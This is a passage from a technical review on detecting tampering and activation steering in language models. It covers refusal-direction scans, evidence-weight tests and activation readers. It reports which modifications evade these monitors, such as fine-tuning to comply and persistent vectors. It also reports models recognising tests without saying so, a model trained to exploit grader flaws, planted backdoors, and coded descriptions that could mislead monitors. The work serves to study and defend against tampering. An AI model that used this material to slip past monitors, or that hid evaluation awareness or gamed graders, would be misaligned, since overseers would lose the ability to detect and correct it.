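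The separation also depends heavily on the choice of prompts. When Messenger resampled the 16 pairs, the 95% confidence intervals had a median width of about 3.4, and 62% of them included the threshold of 3.5. The scores also tend to be too high, because the scanner uses the same prompts to choose the direction and to measure the separation. But storing the parameters at lower precision changed the scores of one Llama model by at most 4.4%, so this kind of harmless conversion should rarely cause an alarm.

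How visible the tampering was depended on the method:

| What happened to the model | Separation | Direction compared with the original | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training, or training on data without refusals | 0.5–1.4 | Very different where measured | 75–95% |
| Refusal direction removed from the parameters (Llama 3.1 8B) | 3.3, down from 5.7 | Cosine as low as 0.30 | 93% |
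| Refusal direction removed by another recipe (Gemma 2 9B) | 4.5, down from 4.7 | Average cosine 0.84 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning to comply (DarkIdol, based on Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.5, down from 5.7 | Preserved | 97% |

Measuring the separation reveals the first two kinds of change. The modified Gemma model passes that test, but Messenger counts it as caught by the comparison with the original. That is generous, because at the layer the scanner would use, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, both within the stated limits. The model fails the comparison only if the operator also checks other layers, where the cosine fell as low as 0.70.

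Neither check catches DarkIdol. Its separation stayed above 4 at every layer tested, so choosing a different layer wouldn't help. Its activations still differ between harmful and harmless requests, but it complies with both. Messenger suggests that the fine-tuning may have changed only the last layers or the final step from activations to words, but the training procedure isn't public.

The scanner would also miss most other interventions an operator might worry about. Planting a fact about golf or Roman concrete shouldn't change how a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. And if someone adds the same steering vector at the scanned layer on every prompt, both averages shift by the same amount, so the separation at that layer doesn't change.

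## Testing a belief by giving the model new evidence

A probe or a scan measures a model's state at one moment. An operator can also give the model new evidence and see how its answer changes. A model may put the probability of heads at 0.74 in two runs, in one because it read 64 tosses and in the other because someone added a vector. If a few more tosses change the two answers by different amounts, the operator learns that the model's states differed even though its first answers matched.

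### How steering and examples add up

Bigelow and colleagues, who describe steering as a shift in the model's prior odds, also worked out how the size of the shift should depend on the steering strength. With α for the strength and N for the number of examples in the prompt, the log-odds that the model gives to a concept c over its opposite c′ are

log [p(c|x)/p(c′|x)] = b + rα + γN^(1−δ).

Here b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples, r is the effect of one unit of steering strength, and γ and δ describe how quickly the examples add up.

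Adding a vector raises a linear probe's score in proportion to the vector's strength, so the steering term is linear if the later layers read the concept from the activation as such a probe would. The evidence term grows more slowly than the number of examples because each further example affects the model less than the one before. If every example counted equally, δ would be zero.

The experiments used five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. For each persona there were 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a certain statement, and the prompt contained up to 128 examples answered as the persona would answer them. The formula, which closely fitted Llama-3.1-8B's answers, also predicts how many examples it takes for the persona's answer to become more likely than not:

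N* = [−(b + rα)/γ]^(1/(1−δ)).

These predictions correlated at 0.97 with the observed switching points. The formula fails at high strengths, where the effect of steering is no longer steady. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

Many mixtures of steering and evidence produce the same answer. Suppose that b = −6, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, so that N examples contribute √N. The model then reaches a probability of 0.5 in each of the following ways, but nine more examples move it by different amounts:

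| How the model reached 0.5 | Probability after nine more examples |
|---|---|
| 36 examples | 0.67 |
| 9 examples, and steering that adds 3 to the log-odds | 0.78 |
| No examples, and steering that adds 6 | 0.95 |

The belief of the model that has seen the fewest examples changes the most, because each additional example has less effect than the one before. Without this decline (δ = 0), nine more examples would add the same amount to the log-odds in every row, and new evidence would not help detect steering.

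### How many observations a belief is worth

We can measure this difference with coin tosses. An ideal observer who has seen k heads in n tosses predicts heads with probability p = (k + 1)/(n + 2), so one head in 2 tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 0.5. If the next 16 tosses contain only 4 heads, the first prediction falls to 6/20, or 0.30, but the second falls only to 25/58, or 0.43, because the second belief had a greater evidence weight.

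To measure evidence weight in a language model, Li and colleagues prepare many runs in which the model learns, in one way or another, that a proportion π of tosses came up heads. They then append m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads, ask for a prediction, and fit

p(after) = c + aπ + Sκ.

The slope a is how much of the old belief remains in the answer, and S is how strongly the answer follows the new tosses. The evidence weight is

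w = m·a/S.

For the ideal observer, a = n/(n + m + 2) and S = m/(n + m + 2), so w equals n. With 40 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 0.69 and S is 0.28, so w is 40. Some models give answers that are too close to 0.5, but this shrinks both slopes by the same factor and leaves w unchanged.

### The same evidence in different forms

Li and colleagues applied this to nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Besides the four kinds of prompt and the steering already described, they tried a sixth route, copying activations from the end of a long record of tosses into a short one. They asked for the prediction in two ways, as the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses or as the probability that the next toss is heads. An ideal observer would treat a written-out record of 64 tosses and a summary of its counts as the same evidence, and every entry in this table would be 64:

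| Model | Record, expected number | Summary, expected number | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

When given a record of 64 tosses, the nine models changed their beliefs as if they had seen between 20 and 53. When given a summary of the 64 tosses instead, they changed their beliefs as if they had seen between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

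Li and colleagues also made a more direct comparison, without regression. They took records and summaries that led a model to the same prediction for the next toss, within 0.02, and appended the same sixteen tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran themselves, the prediction moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far with the summary as with the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far with the record as with the summary. In Qwen3-32B, it moved equally far with both.

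The wording of the question had an even larger effect on a rate quoted from a source. Qwen3-8B gave such a rate as much weight as 288 tosses when asked for the expected number of heads, but as much as 10 when asked about the next toss. The layout of the new evidence also mattered. When sixteen new tosses came after a record of 64 on a separate line, Llama-3.1-8B's continuation of the sequence followed them with a slope of 0.36, but they had no effect when they were on the same line as the record.

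Li and colleagues propose that these models keep no running count of the evidence. Each time a model answers, it recomputes both the prediction and the evidence weight from the text it attends to. To test this, they hid the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from all text after the record in Llama-3.1-8B. The model had processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view, so a running count would have survived. Instead, the belief kept only 34% of its content and 29% of its weight. By contrast, when Afendulev and colleagues asked models to name the source of an answer, deleting the document never changed the reply. A model can evidently store where an answer came from without storing how much evidence supports it.

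Reasoning in writing before answering restored the weight in three of the models. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, and 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 in either form. The answer followed the written count even when that count was wrong. In 183 cases, Qwen3.8-27B's miscount pointed to a different answer than the correct count did, and the model answered from its miscount in 179 of them.

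Proprietary models came closer to the ideal. For Gemini 4 Argon with reasoning off and Claude Opus 5.5 at its lowest reasoning setting, both the record and the summary counted as 58 to 66 tosses. For GPT-6 Sol, also with reasoning off, the record counted as 67 to 72 and the summary as 39 to 49. It isn't clear why these models do better, because outsiders can't see how they compute their replies. A test calibrated on small open models may not work on them.

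### What new evidence does to a steered belief

If evidence weight comes from rereading the text, a belief created by steering should have none, because no text supports it. Li and colleagues tested this by adding a vector once, at the last 4 or 16 tokens of a record of sixteen tosses, and letting the model continue without it. They compared the results of adding and subtracting the vector with the difference between natural records containing 75% and 25% heads. They then appended sixteen new tosses, or a neutral passage of the same length about a town library:

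| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial effect of the vector, as a share of the natural difference | 92–109% | 89–154% | 31–103% |
| Share of that effect left after sixteen tosses | −5 to 12% | 7–24% | 34–61% |
| The same for natural records | 42% | 43% | 29% |
| Share of the vector's effect left after the neutral passage | 156–166% | 100–107% | 59–60% |
| The same for natural records | 90% | 87% | 80% |

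In the two 8-billion-parameter models, the vector produced the same answer as the record, and adding sixteen tosses mostly reversed its effect. The extra text alone was not responsible, since the neutral passage did not have the same result. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neutral passage strengthened the vector's effect, perhaps because it drew attention away from the record and left the steered tokens with a larger share of the attention.

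Qwen3.8-27B kept the steered belief at least as well as a natural one. Li and colleagues had predicted that evidence would erase the steered belief in the larger models too, and this was the only larger model in which they could check. Three quarters of its layers replace attention to earlier tokens with a recurrent state, a running summary that the model updates at each token. A change to that summary could last longer than a change to a few tokens that the model can ignore. But the model also belongs to a newer generation than the other two, so its architecture may not be the reason.

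New tosses moved the steered models' predictions about as much as usual. In Llama-3.1-8B, the slope S was 0.53 to 0.54 with steering and 0.58 for natural records. A monitor that measured only how far new evidence moved an answer would have detected almost no difference. The steered and natural cases differ in where the answer ends up. Suppose a record contains 8 heads in 16 tosses, and a vector raises the prediction from 0.50 to 0.72, the value for 12 heads in 16. After 16 more tosses with 8 heads, an ideal observer who had seen 12 heads in the first 16 would predict 0.62. If the new tosses completely undo the steering, the prediction returns to 0.50.

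A persistent vector, which someone keeps adding at every token, instead contributes an offset to the log-odds that evidence doesn't remove, as in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. The offset was constant in Llama-3.1-8B and grew with the number of new tosses in Qwen3.8-27B. In Qwen3-8B, the persistent vector didn't change the current answer, but once new tosses arrived, it shifted the log-odds by 1.0 to 2.3 and cut the model's response to the tosses from 0.67 to 0.10. So a test with new evidence could reveal steering that doesn't visibly affect the current answer.

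Someone who wanted a steered belief to pass the test might also try to add evidence weight. Li and colleagues computed the average difference between the activations for records of 64 and 8 tosses, and added it to the activations for the short record. In Llama-3.1-8B, the short record still counted as only 3 to 5 tosses, compared with 17 for the long one. Copying the activations at the end of a long record into a short one also failed to transfer any weight. But the researchers tried only these two methods, and a persistent vector can make a belief resist evidence without imitating a long record.

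*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) gives a related reason why steering stores facts poorly: the model was not trained to read a shift in its activations. The paper cites a memory system by Zhao and Jones that does store facts, because they trained the model and the part that reads the memory together. A model trained to use added vectors might therefore hold a steered belief much more firmly than the two small models did.

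### Whether the model computes from a steered state

A steering vector can change an answer by changing something the model reasons from, or just by making certain words more likely. This matters for the test because only the first kind of change should lead to sensible answers when the follow-up question changes. Shih, Winnicki and Darve found examples of both in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026).

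They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down its position after each one. Part of the position is a single bit that depends on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the activation at the token where the model had written its current position, without changing the text, and then gave the model the next move. In two versions of the task, the model applied the move to the edited position in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When they kept the edit and changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, which shows that the model was computing its answer from the edited position rather than repeating an answer supplied by the edit.

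An edit like this is the hardest case for a test that appends new evidence, because the false belief updates as a real one would. The best clue is that the model's answers no longer follow from its own written steps. A reader can find the mistake by working through the moves from the last written position.

More conventional steering did not behave like this. Shih and colleagues took prompts with mismatched examples, such as "dog" paired with the Spanish word for cat, and tried to restore the correct task with a vector. They made the vector by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts with correct examples. They used a past-tense task in Qwen and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama, and measured each intervention against the effect of copying the correct prompt's activations into the chosen layer and every later one:

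| Intervention at a single layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the activation from the correct prompt | 1% | −2% |
| Adding the vector, scaled to the natural difference between the prompts | 1% | 2% |
| Adding the vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

At full strength, the vector was 77 times as large as the natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. Subtracting it a few layers later removed its effect on the task, so it had not created a lasting state in the model. For each model, Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer where steering worked well, so these ratios may not be typical. Where steering needs vectors this large, a detector that compares activations with ordinary traffic would probably find them before anyone needed to test the belief.

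Reading a belief with a probe can't replace asking the model about it, because a probe can detect a belief that hardly affects what the model does. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences for which they knew the correct belief exactly. They then fine-tuned the models on decisions for which part of that belief was irrelevant. After supervised fine-tuning, a probe could still recover most of the irrelevant part, but its influence on the model's decisions had fallen to 15% of the original level.

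### The path a belief takes

Activations can still show how a belief changes with the evidence. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution. Its activations for distributions with means between 300 and 700 lay along a smooth curve, or one-dimensional manifold.

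After 1,000 numbers, the mean jumped from 300 to 700, and the model's predicted mean soon followed. Its predictions also became much more spread out and took about 300 tokens to return to the true spread, so the model was highly uncertain while it moved from one belief to the other.

Steering by adding half of the average difference between the activations for 300 and 700 moved the activations along a different path. The predicted mean moved to about 500, but the predictions spread far beyond the intended distribution. As with the days of the week, steering along the curve worked better and kept the spread close to the original.

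This suggests checking the whole range of answers a model considers likely, since steering can produce the right average with the wrong spread. But a real change in the evidence also widens the spread for a few hundred tokens, so a sudden widening is more suspicious if the record of the conversation shows no change in the text. Steering that follows the curve would produce neither the wrong spread nor the sudden widening.

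Because of the curve, a probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350 worked only on nearby values, although linear probes trained on all the means distinguished them with 87 to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer. A monitor that measured a belief along one fixed direction would become inaccurate once the belief had changed enough.

A model's beliefs also follow paths as it reads ordinary prose. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rated after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was so far. A linear probe predicted these ratings from activations on the story alone, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. A monitor could use such a probe to track the belief through a text without stopping to ask the model questions.

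Steering towards one emotion also changed the ratings of others. For example, steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. This spillover was generally stronger between emotions that were close together on the manifold. An operator could look for such side effects by asking related questions, but a sad event in the story could plausibly have similar effects. Steering a single layer along a probe's direction had no lasting effect because later layers corrected it, so the researchers had to steer seven layers at once. A difference-of-means vector worked at a single layer.

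### Testing a copy of a live session

An operator can't add coin tosses to a customer's conversation, but can add them to a copy. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, developed a method for this, which they call forked futures. They store the model's state after it has read a text, and only then choose what to ask next, so the stored state can't depend on the question. Each follow-up k leads from the stored state h to a distribution of responses, σ(k, h). The distance between two states is

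D(h, h′) = average over k of JS(σ(k, h), σ(k, h′)),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are that is zero when they are identical. Ma and colleagues included pairs of states that give the same current answer but should respond differently to a later request. They were studying how models organise information and did not test steering, but the same procedure would work on a live session:

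1. Copy the KV cache at the end of the conversation, together with the recurrent state if the model has one.
2. Make several branches from the copy. Append evidence for the model's answer to one, evidence against it to another, and a neutral passage of the same length to a third.
3. Ask the same question in every branch, and read the probabilities of the possible answers directly, which avoids the noise of drawing one at random.
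4. Compare the results with those from ordinary conversations that led to the same answer by a known route.

Where the branches run also matters, because a persistent vector would still be active on the original server, while only its traces in the cache would remain on a trusted one. If the same branches gave different answers on the two servers, something on the original server would still be acting on the model. Li and colleagues added their one-time vectors at no more than 16 tokens, so it isn't known how well evidence would overcome the traces of a vector that had been active throughout a long conversation.

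No pattern of responses in the coin experiments belongs to steering alone:

| What happens in the branches | Steering that can cause it | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence changes the answer easily, and the neutral passage does not | A one-time vector in Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B | A belief based on little evidence |
| Evidence barely changes the answer | A persistent vector in Qwen3-8B | An instruction to ignore observations, or a strong prior |
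| The answer changes about as much as it would after a real record | A one-time vector in Qwen3.8-27B | Real evidence |

Even an unsteered model can have an unexpectedly strong prior. When Llama-3.1-8B had been told nothing about the coin, its estimate of the number of heads in the next hundred tosses changed as slowly as if it had already seen 887 tosses. An operator who treated resistance to evidence as a sign of steering would constantly flag this model. The operator can rule out some innocent explanations, such as an instruction to ignore observations, by checking the recorded prompt.

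A single conversation isn't enough to calculate w either, because the slope a comes from comparing runs with different content. The operator would need reference conversations with the same model, kind of question and layout of evidence, since each of these changed the weight in the coin experiments. Questions without exact answers are harder, because nobody knows how many observations a news report about a company should be worth. The references for those would have to come from the model's ordinary behaviour. No published experiment gives a false-positive rate for such a test on real traffic.

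A customer could try a weaker version of this test by sending the same conversation several times with different evidence at the end. Li and colleagues tested the largest models similarly, through a paid interface, sampling up to 32 answers per prompt. But any steering the provider applies would affect every request, and a customer who can't see the system prompt couldn't tell a persistent steering vector from a hidden instruction.

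The test could also miss steering in models that reason before they answer. In the coin experiments with reasoning, which involved no steering, the model counted the evidence again in writing and answered from the total. A steered model that did the same could give a normal answer in every branch even if the vector affected its other answers. The operator could switch reasoning off in the branches, but the test would then not match how the customer uses the model.

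The method also hasn't been tested on beliefs put into a model's parameters by fine-tuning or knowledge edits, so it isn't known how many observations a planted fact is equivalent to. Li and colleagues studied only beliefs created by prompts and by changes to activations. They suggest fine-tuning two copies of a model to make the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability, and then giving both the same contrary evidence. If the copies revised the prediction at different rates, the rate of revision might reveal something about how a belief got into the parameters.

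## Trained readers that put activations into words

A trained reader is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words. It might reveal something the operator didn't think to look for, whereas probes and tests with new evidence check only for what the operator already has in mind. It might also show what is unusual about an activation, which an anomaly score doesn't. Readers have helped auditors work out why a model behaved strangely. They are less help with provenance, because a description of what an activation contains doesn't show how that content got there.

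### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built readers that answer questions. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model whose activations it reads, the target. It works like this:

1. The target processes a text, and the operator records its activations at one layer for one or more tokens.
2. The operator writes a prompt for the oracle. It contains the layer number, a placeholder token for each recorded activation, and a question, such as whether the text is positive.
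3. The oracle starts to process this prompt. After its second layer, the software adds one recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

   h′ = h + |h|·v/|v|

4. The oracle's remaining layers process the result, and the oracle writes an answer.

An oracle is therefore itself a steered model. The formula scales the added vector to match the length of the activation it is added to, so the oracle receives the direction of v but not its length.

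The training used about a million examples whose answers were available from the text. Some were questions about the target's system prompt, such as what tone it required. Others were yes-or-no questions, and in others the oracle had to produce up to 20 tokens from before or after those whose activations were recorded. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one GPU.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested oracles on models fine-tuned to hide something, a kind of model not included in the oracles' training. Twenty Gemma models each gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, the oracle received the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's on the same prompt. An auditing agent using the oracle could then typically identify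 the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

An oracle can train only on questions whose answers researchers already have. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this with two models that train each other. The verbaliser receives one activation h in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an activation R(z). Training minimises the average squared error,

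L = average of |h − R(z)|²,

over many activations and the descriptions that the verbaliser writes for them.

Before this, both models learn from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a text and lists the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write this list from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. The two then train together without further labels. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction error more likely. A penalty on the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point keeps the text readable. The reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions.

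The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L/(average of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, up from 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries.

A score like this applies only to the kind of text it was measured on. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, trained a small autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B on web pages and chats. It explained 63% of the variance on new web pages and chats, but only 30% on the model's written reasoning.

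The score can also be high when the description leaves out a small steering vector. The method scales every activation to length 1 before comparing it with its reconstruction. Adding a vector a tenth as long as the activation, at a right angle to it, moves the scaled activation by a squared distance of about 0.01, so leaving that vector out of the description would lower the score very little.

### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

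Anthropic used autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated the descriptions as hypotheses and checked them in other ways:

| What the descriptions suggested | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|
| An early version answered an English prompt in Russian because it took the user for a Russian speaker | It still did so after they changed "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne". They later found training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers |
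| The model reported 491 when a rigged tool returned 492, because it had already worked out the answer | They traced which internal features contributed to the output, and one for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for 92 |
| The model planned to end a line with "rabbit" before writing it | They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt both versions, and steered with the difference. The rhyme changed about half the time |

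The training data is the most convincing check, because it existed independently of the reader. The rhyme experiment is weaker evidence that the description was accurate, since the reconstructor can turn any text into an activation. Vitenko used the same editing method to shorten a model's reasoning, and notes that text written by hand, without the verbaliser, might also have worked.

The autoencoder's descriptions also showed signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. The researchers took descriptions of 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, and counted the transcript as aware if any description referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 coding sessions from Anthropic's own use, two counted as aware, and both were about designing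 evaluations.

Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change that belief. They steered the model with a vector for being tested, at a strength of a tenth of the average activation. On all six evaluations, adding the vector raised the measured awareness of being tested, and subtracting the vector lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every one, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

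These results support using the measure to compare conditions, but not to estimate how strongly the model suspects a test. On an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the autoencoder's output showed suspicion of a test in fewer transcripts than the model's own text did. A sample of fifty tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage.

In a separate test, an auditing agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers. The agent could discover this training goal by using an autoencoder, without seeing the training data. However, the autoencoder started as a copy of the altered model, so it may already have contained information about the flaws.

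### Naming an injected concept

In these audits, nobody knew for certain what the activations contained. An added vector gives a reader a known concept to find. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made vectors for 58 concepts, most of them adapted from Lindsey's concept-injection experiment, and dropped "xylophones" because its vector didn't make the model talk about xylophones. They injected the other 57 into Qwen3-8B while it read 48 web documents, using

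h′ = h + αmv,

where v has length 1 and m is the median length of an activation at layer 12, where they added it. A language model then judged whether each description was noticeably about the concept. The presence rate is the share of descriptions that were, averaged over all 2,736 pairs of concept and document.

They measured this rate at several strengths, but their standard comparison used α = 1, where the added vector is as long as a typical activation. In the awareness tests, Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 at a tenth of that relative strength, but at every layer. The standard autoencoder, which was trained on layer 24, named the concept more often when it read layer 12 or 18. A version that read layers 8 to 35 together was more sensitive than the standard one. An operator who doesn't know where someone added a vector should therefore give the reader several layers.

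De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, took a different approach. Their reader receives a direction v and writes example texts that should produce it in the target. The score of a text x is its best match at any token,

s(v, x) = max over tokens t of cos(v, h(t)),

where h(t) is the target's activation at token t. Reinforcement learning rewards the reader for a high score, so training needs no written labels. Anyone with the target model can run the text through it and check the score.

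They tested this reader on Qwen3.6-27B with steering vectors of two kinds: differences of means for 334 concepts, and vectors that a training procedure had produced for 119 behaviours. A judge saw eight texts and chose the right concept from ten:

| Source of the eight texts | Differences of means | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Reader that writes examples | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
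| Best matches in 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Untrained copy of the model | 19.5% | 13.2% |

These results are excellent, but the readers received the steering vector by itself. A monitor gets the vector mixed with everything else in the activation, as in Bazzani and Mossing's test. The monitor could isolate the vector by subtracting the activations of a trusted replay from the ones it recorded, and the reader could then identify what someone had added.

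A trained reader can also help interpret a change to the parameters. De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted backdoors using a minimal form of fine-tuning, in which one vector responds to the trigger and another writes the hidden response into the residual stream. Given the first vector, the reader named 69% of the triggers that were themes, such as Norway, but none that were three-digit numbers. Given the second, 85% of its texts contained the planted words when the trigger was a theme, but only 21% did when it was a number.

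This reader fails on some directions. It produced eight examples for each of 512 sparse autoencoder features, and for about 11% of the features, none of the eight activated the feature. It did worst on rare features and on those that depend on position, such as position in a list or table.

### Accurate reconstructions with invented details

Autoencoders' descriptions contain many invented details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the descriptions from Anthropic's four released autoencoders into individual claims and checked each against the text that the target had read. The text contradicted or didn't support 76 to 93% of the claims. For a text that gave Jonn Hart's real name, one autoencoder produced three different wrong names. Yet a judge reading only the descriptions could pick the text's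 true continuation from ten options 97 to 99% of the time.

Both can be true because training rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor, and a wrong name of the right kind may help almost as much as the right one. Better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more truthful in either of two studies. When Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders themselves, an index of unsupported claims and bad writing rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims was high but stayed roughly constant.

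Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that a reconstruction score can never guarantee that a person will understand a description correctly. Suppose the verbaliser swaps words according to a fixed, reversible code π, and the reconstructor reverses the code before it starts:

R(π⁻¹(π(z))) = R(z).

If an autoencoder's descriptions are in a code that its reconstructor can decode, every reconstruction stays the same, but a person reading the descriptions is misled. Real autoencoders seem to be mostly free of such codes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French, the variance explained fell only slightly. But an uncoded description can still be wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the reconstructor only needs a description to identify a state, and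 a description can do that without explaining the state.

Denamganaï's experiments support this distinction. Monitors had to pick the true account of a conversation. Their scores were scaled so that 0% is no better than using a shuffled description and 100% is perfect. For Qwen2.5-7B, monitors that used the autoencoder scored 58 to 74% when the alternatives described other conversations. When the alternatives were the true account with one or two details changed, a language model scored 12% reading the descriptions and 92 to 100% reading the conversations.

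Themes are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. To reduce unsupported claims, Lek and colleagues changed the training signal. Their Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and a description to help remove the noise. This rewards descriptions that rule out possibilities, even when they don't improve the reconstructor's single best guess. The change slowed the growth of unsupported claims and kept most of the gain in usefulness.

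Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Using these rewards throughout training made the descriptions vague, so they used them only for the last 50 steps. Accuracy improved, but the autoencoder named injected concepts less often, possibly because an injected concept isn't in the text, so a judge checking the text would mark a correct report of it as false. Training a reader to be faithful to the text may therefore make it worse at detecting steering.

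### Reading the text back

Even a correct description may add nothing to the transcript. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared readers with the same language models given only the target's input text. On six kinds of factual question, a trained reader based on Llama 3.1 8B and the text-only model both averaged 64%. With Ministral 8B, the reader scored 61% and the text-only model 68%.

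The same study found that a reader's answers may come from its own training rather than from the target's activations. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target on made-up facts about made-up people, and readers that had not been trained on these facts scored zero. When only the reader had been trained on the facts, it still gave the "right" answers 12 to 45% of the time.

Later readers do better. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the first test with their own invented people. Given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, oracles for three open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with 5% without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The secret-word results also require information that is absent from the text. Readers can therefore extract some of what a target has learned, but an operator needs a text-only comparison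 to know when a reader has done so.

The most relevant test for provenance is whether something in the prompt caused the answer. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to see whether the answer changed. A linear probe on the activations could detect whether the hint had changed the answer. The autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading them recovered little information about its effect.

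Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on 876 wrong answers, half of them caused by a misleading hint. The autoencoder improved early in training, but neither more training nor a better design helped after that. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would otherwise have answered. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against this, at least for the two models in that study. If activations do contain the information, the problem is in what readers learn to put into words.

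### How far to trust an answer

Karvonen and colleagues admit that oracles tend to answer even when they are guessing. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) looked for a confidence score that matches how often an oracle is right. They tested four oracles on the secret-word task with 20 possible words, and the oracles were right on 17 to 65% of samples.

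Asking the oracle to rate its own confidence gave no useful signal. One oracle gave 100% confidence to a right answer in one case and a wrong answer in another. When the researchers repeated the question twenty times in each case, 75% of the samples agreed on the right answer, but only 10% agreed on the wrong one. Agreement across samples gave the best-calibrated confidence for free-text answers, and five labelled secret words were enough to tune it.

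If the auditor can list the possible answers, computing the oracle's probability for each works even better. This raised accuracy on every oracle, and in some cases more than doubled it. An operator asking about provenance has a short list: prompt, pretraining, later change or added vector. But this method always chooses something from the list, so the operator would have to add options for mixed and unknown origins. Calibration on secret words also wouldn't automatically carry over to questions about provenance.

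Training an oracle on the suspect model can make it worse at reading that model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports this for Qwen models that were hiding a word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word. A probe could still find the word inside these oracles, so they had received the information but failed to report it. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their word, which were harder for every oracle to read.

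A likely reason is that the hidden word was present throughout training and never helped the oracle choose between answers. Similarly, if an operator trains a reader on live traffic while someone adds the same steering vector to every request, the reader may learn to ignore that vector.

### Why naming a concept doesn't reveal its source

If a reader describes a user as Russian and nothing in the conversation suggests it, steering could be the cause. However, most of an autoencoder's specific claims have no support in the text anyway. A claim that recurs over many tokens is less likely to be made up, but it could still come from the model's training. In the audit of Opus 4.6, the descriptions referred to Russian persistently and before any plausible cue, as they might if someone were adding a vector, but the cause was faulty training data.

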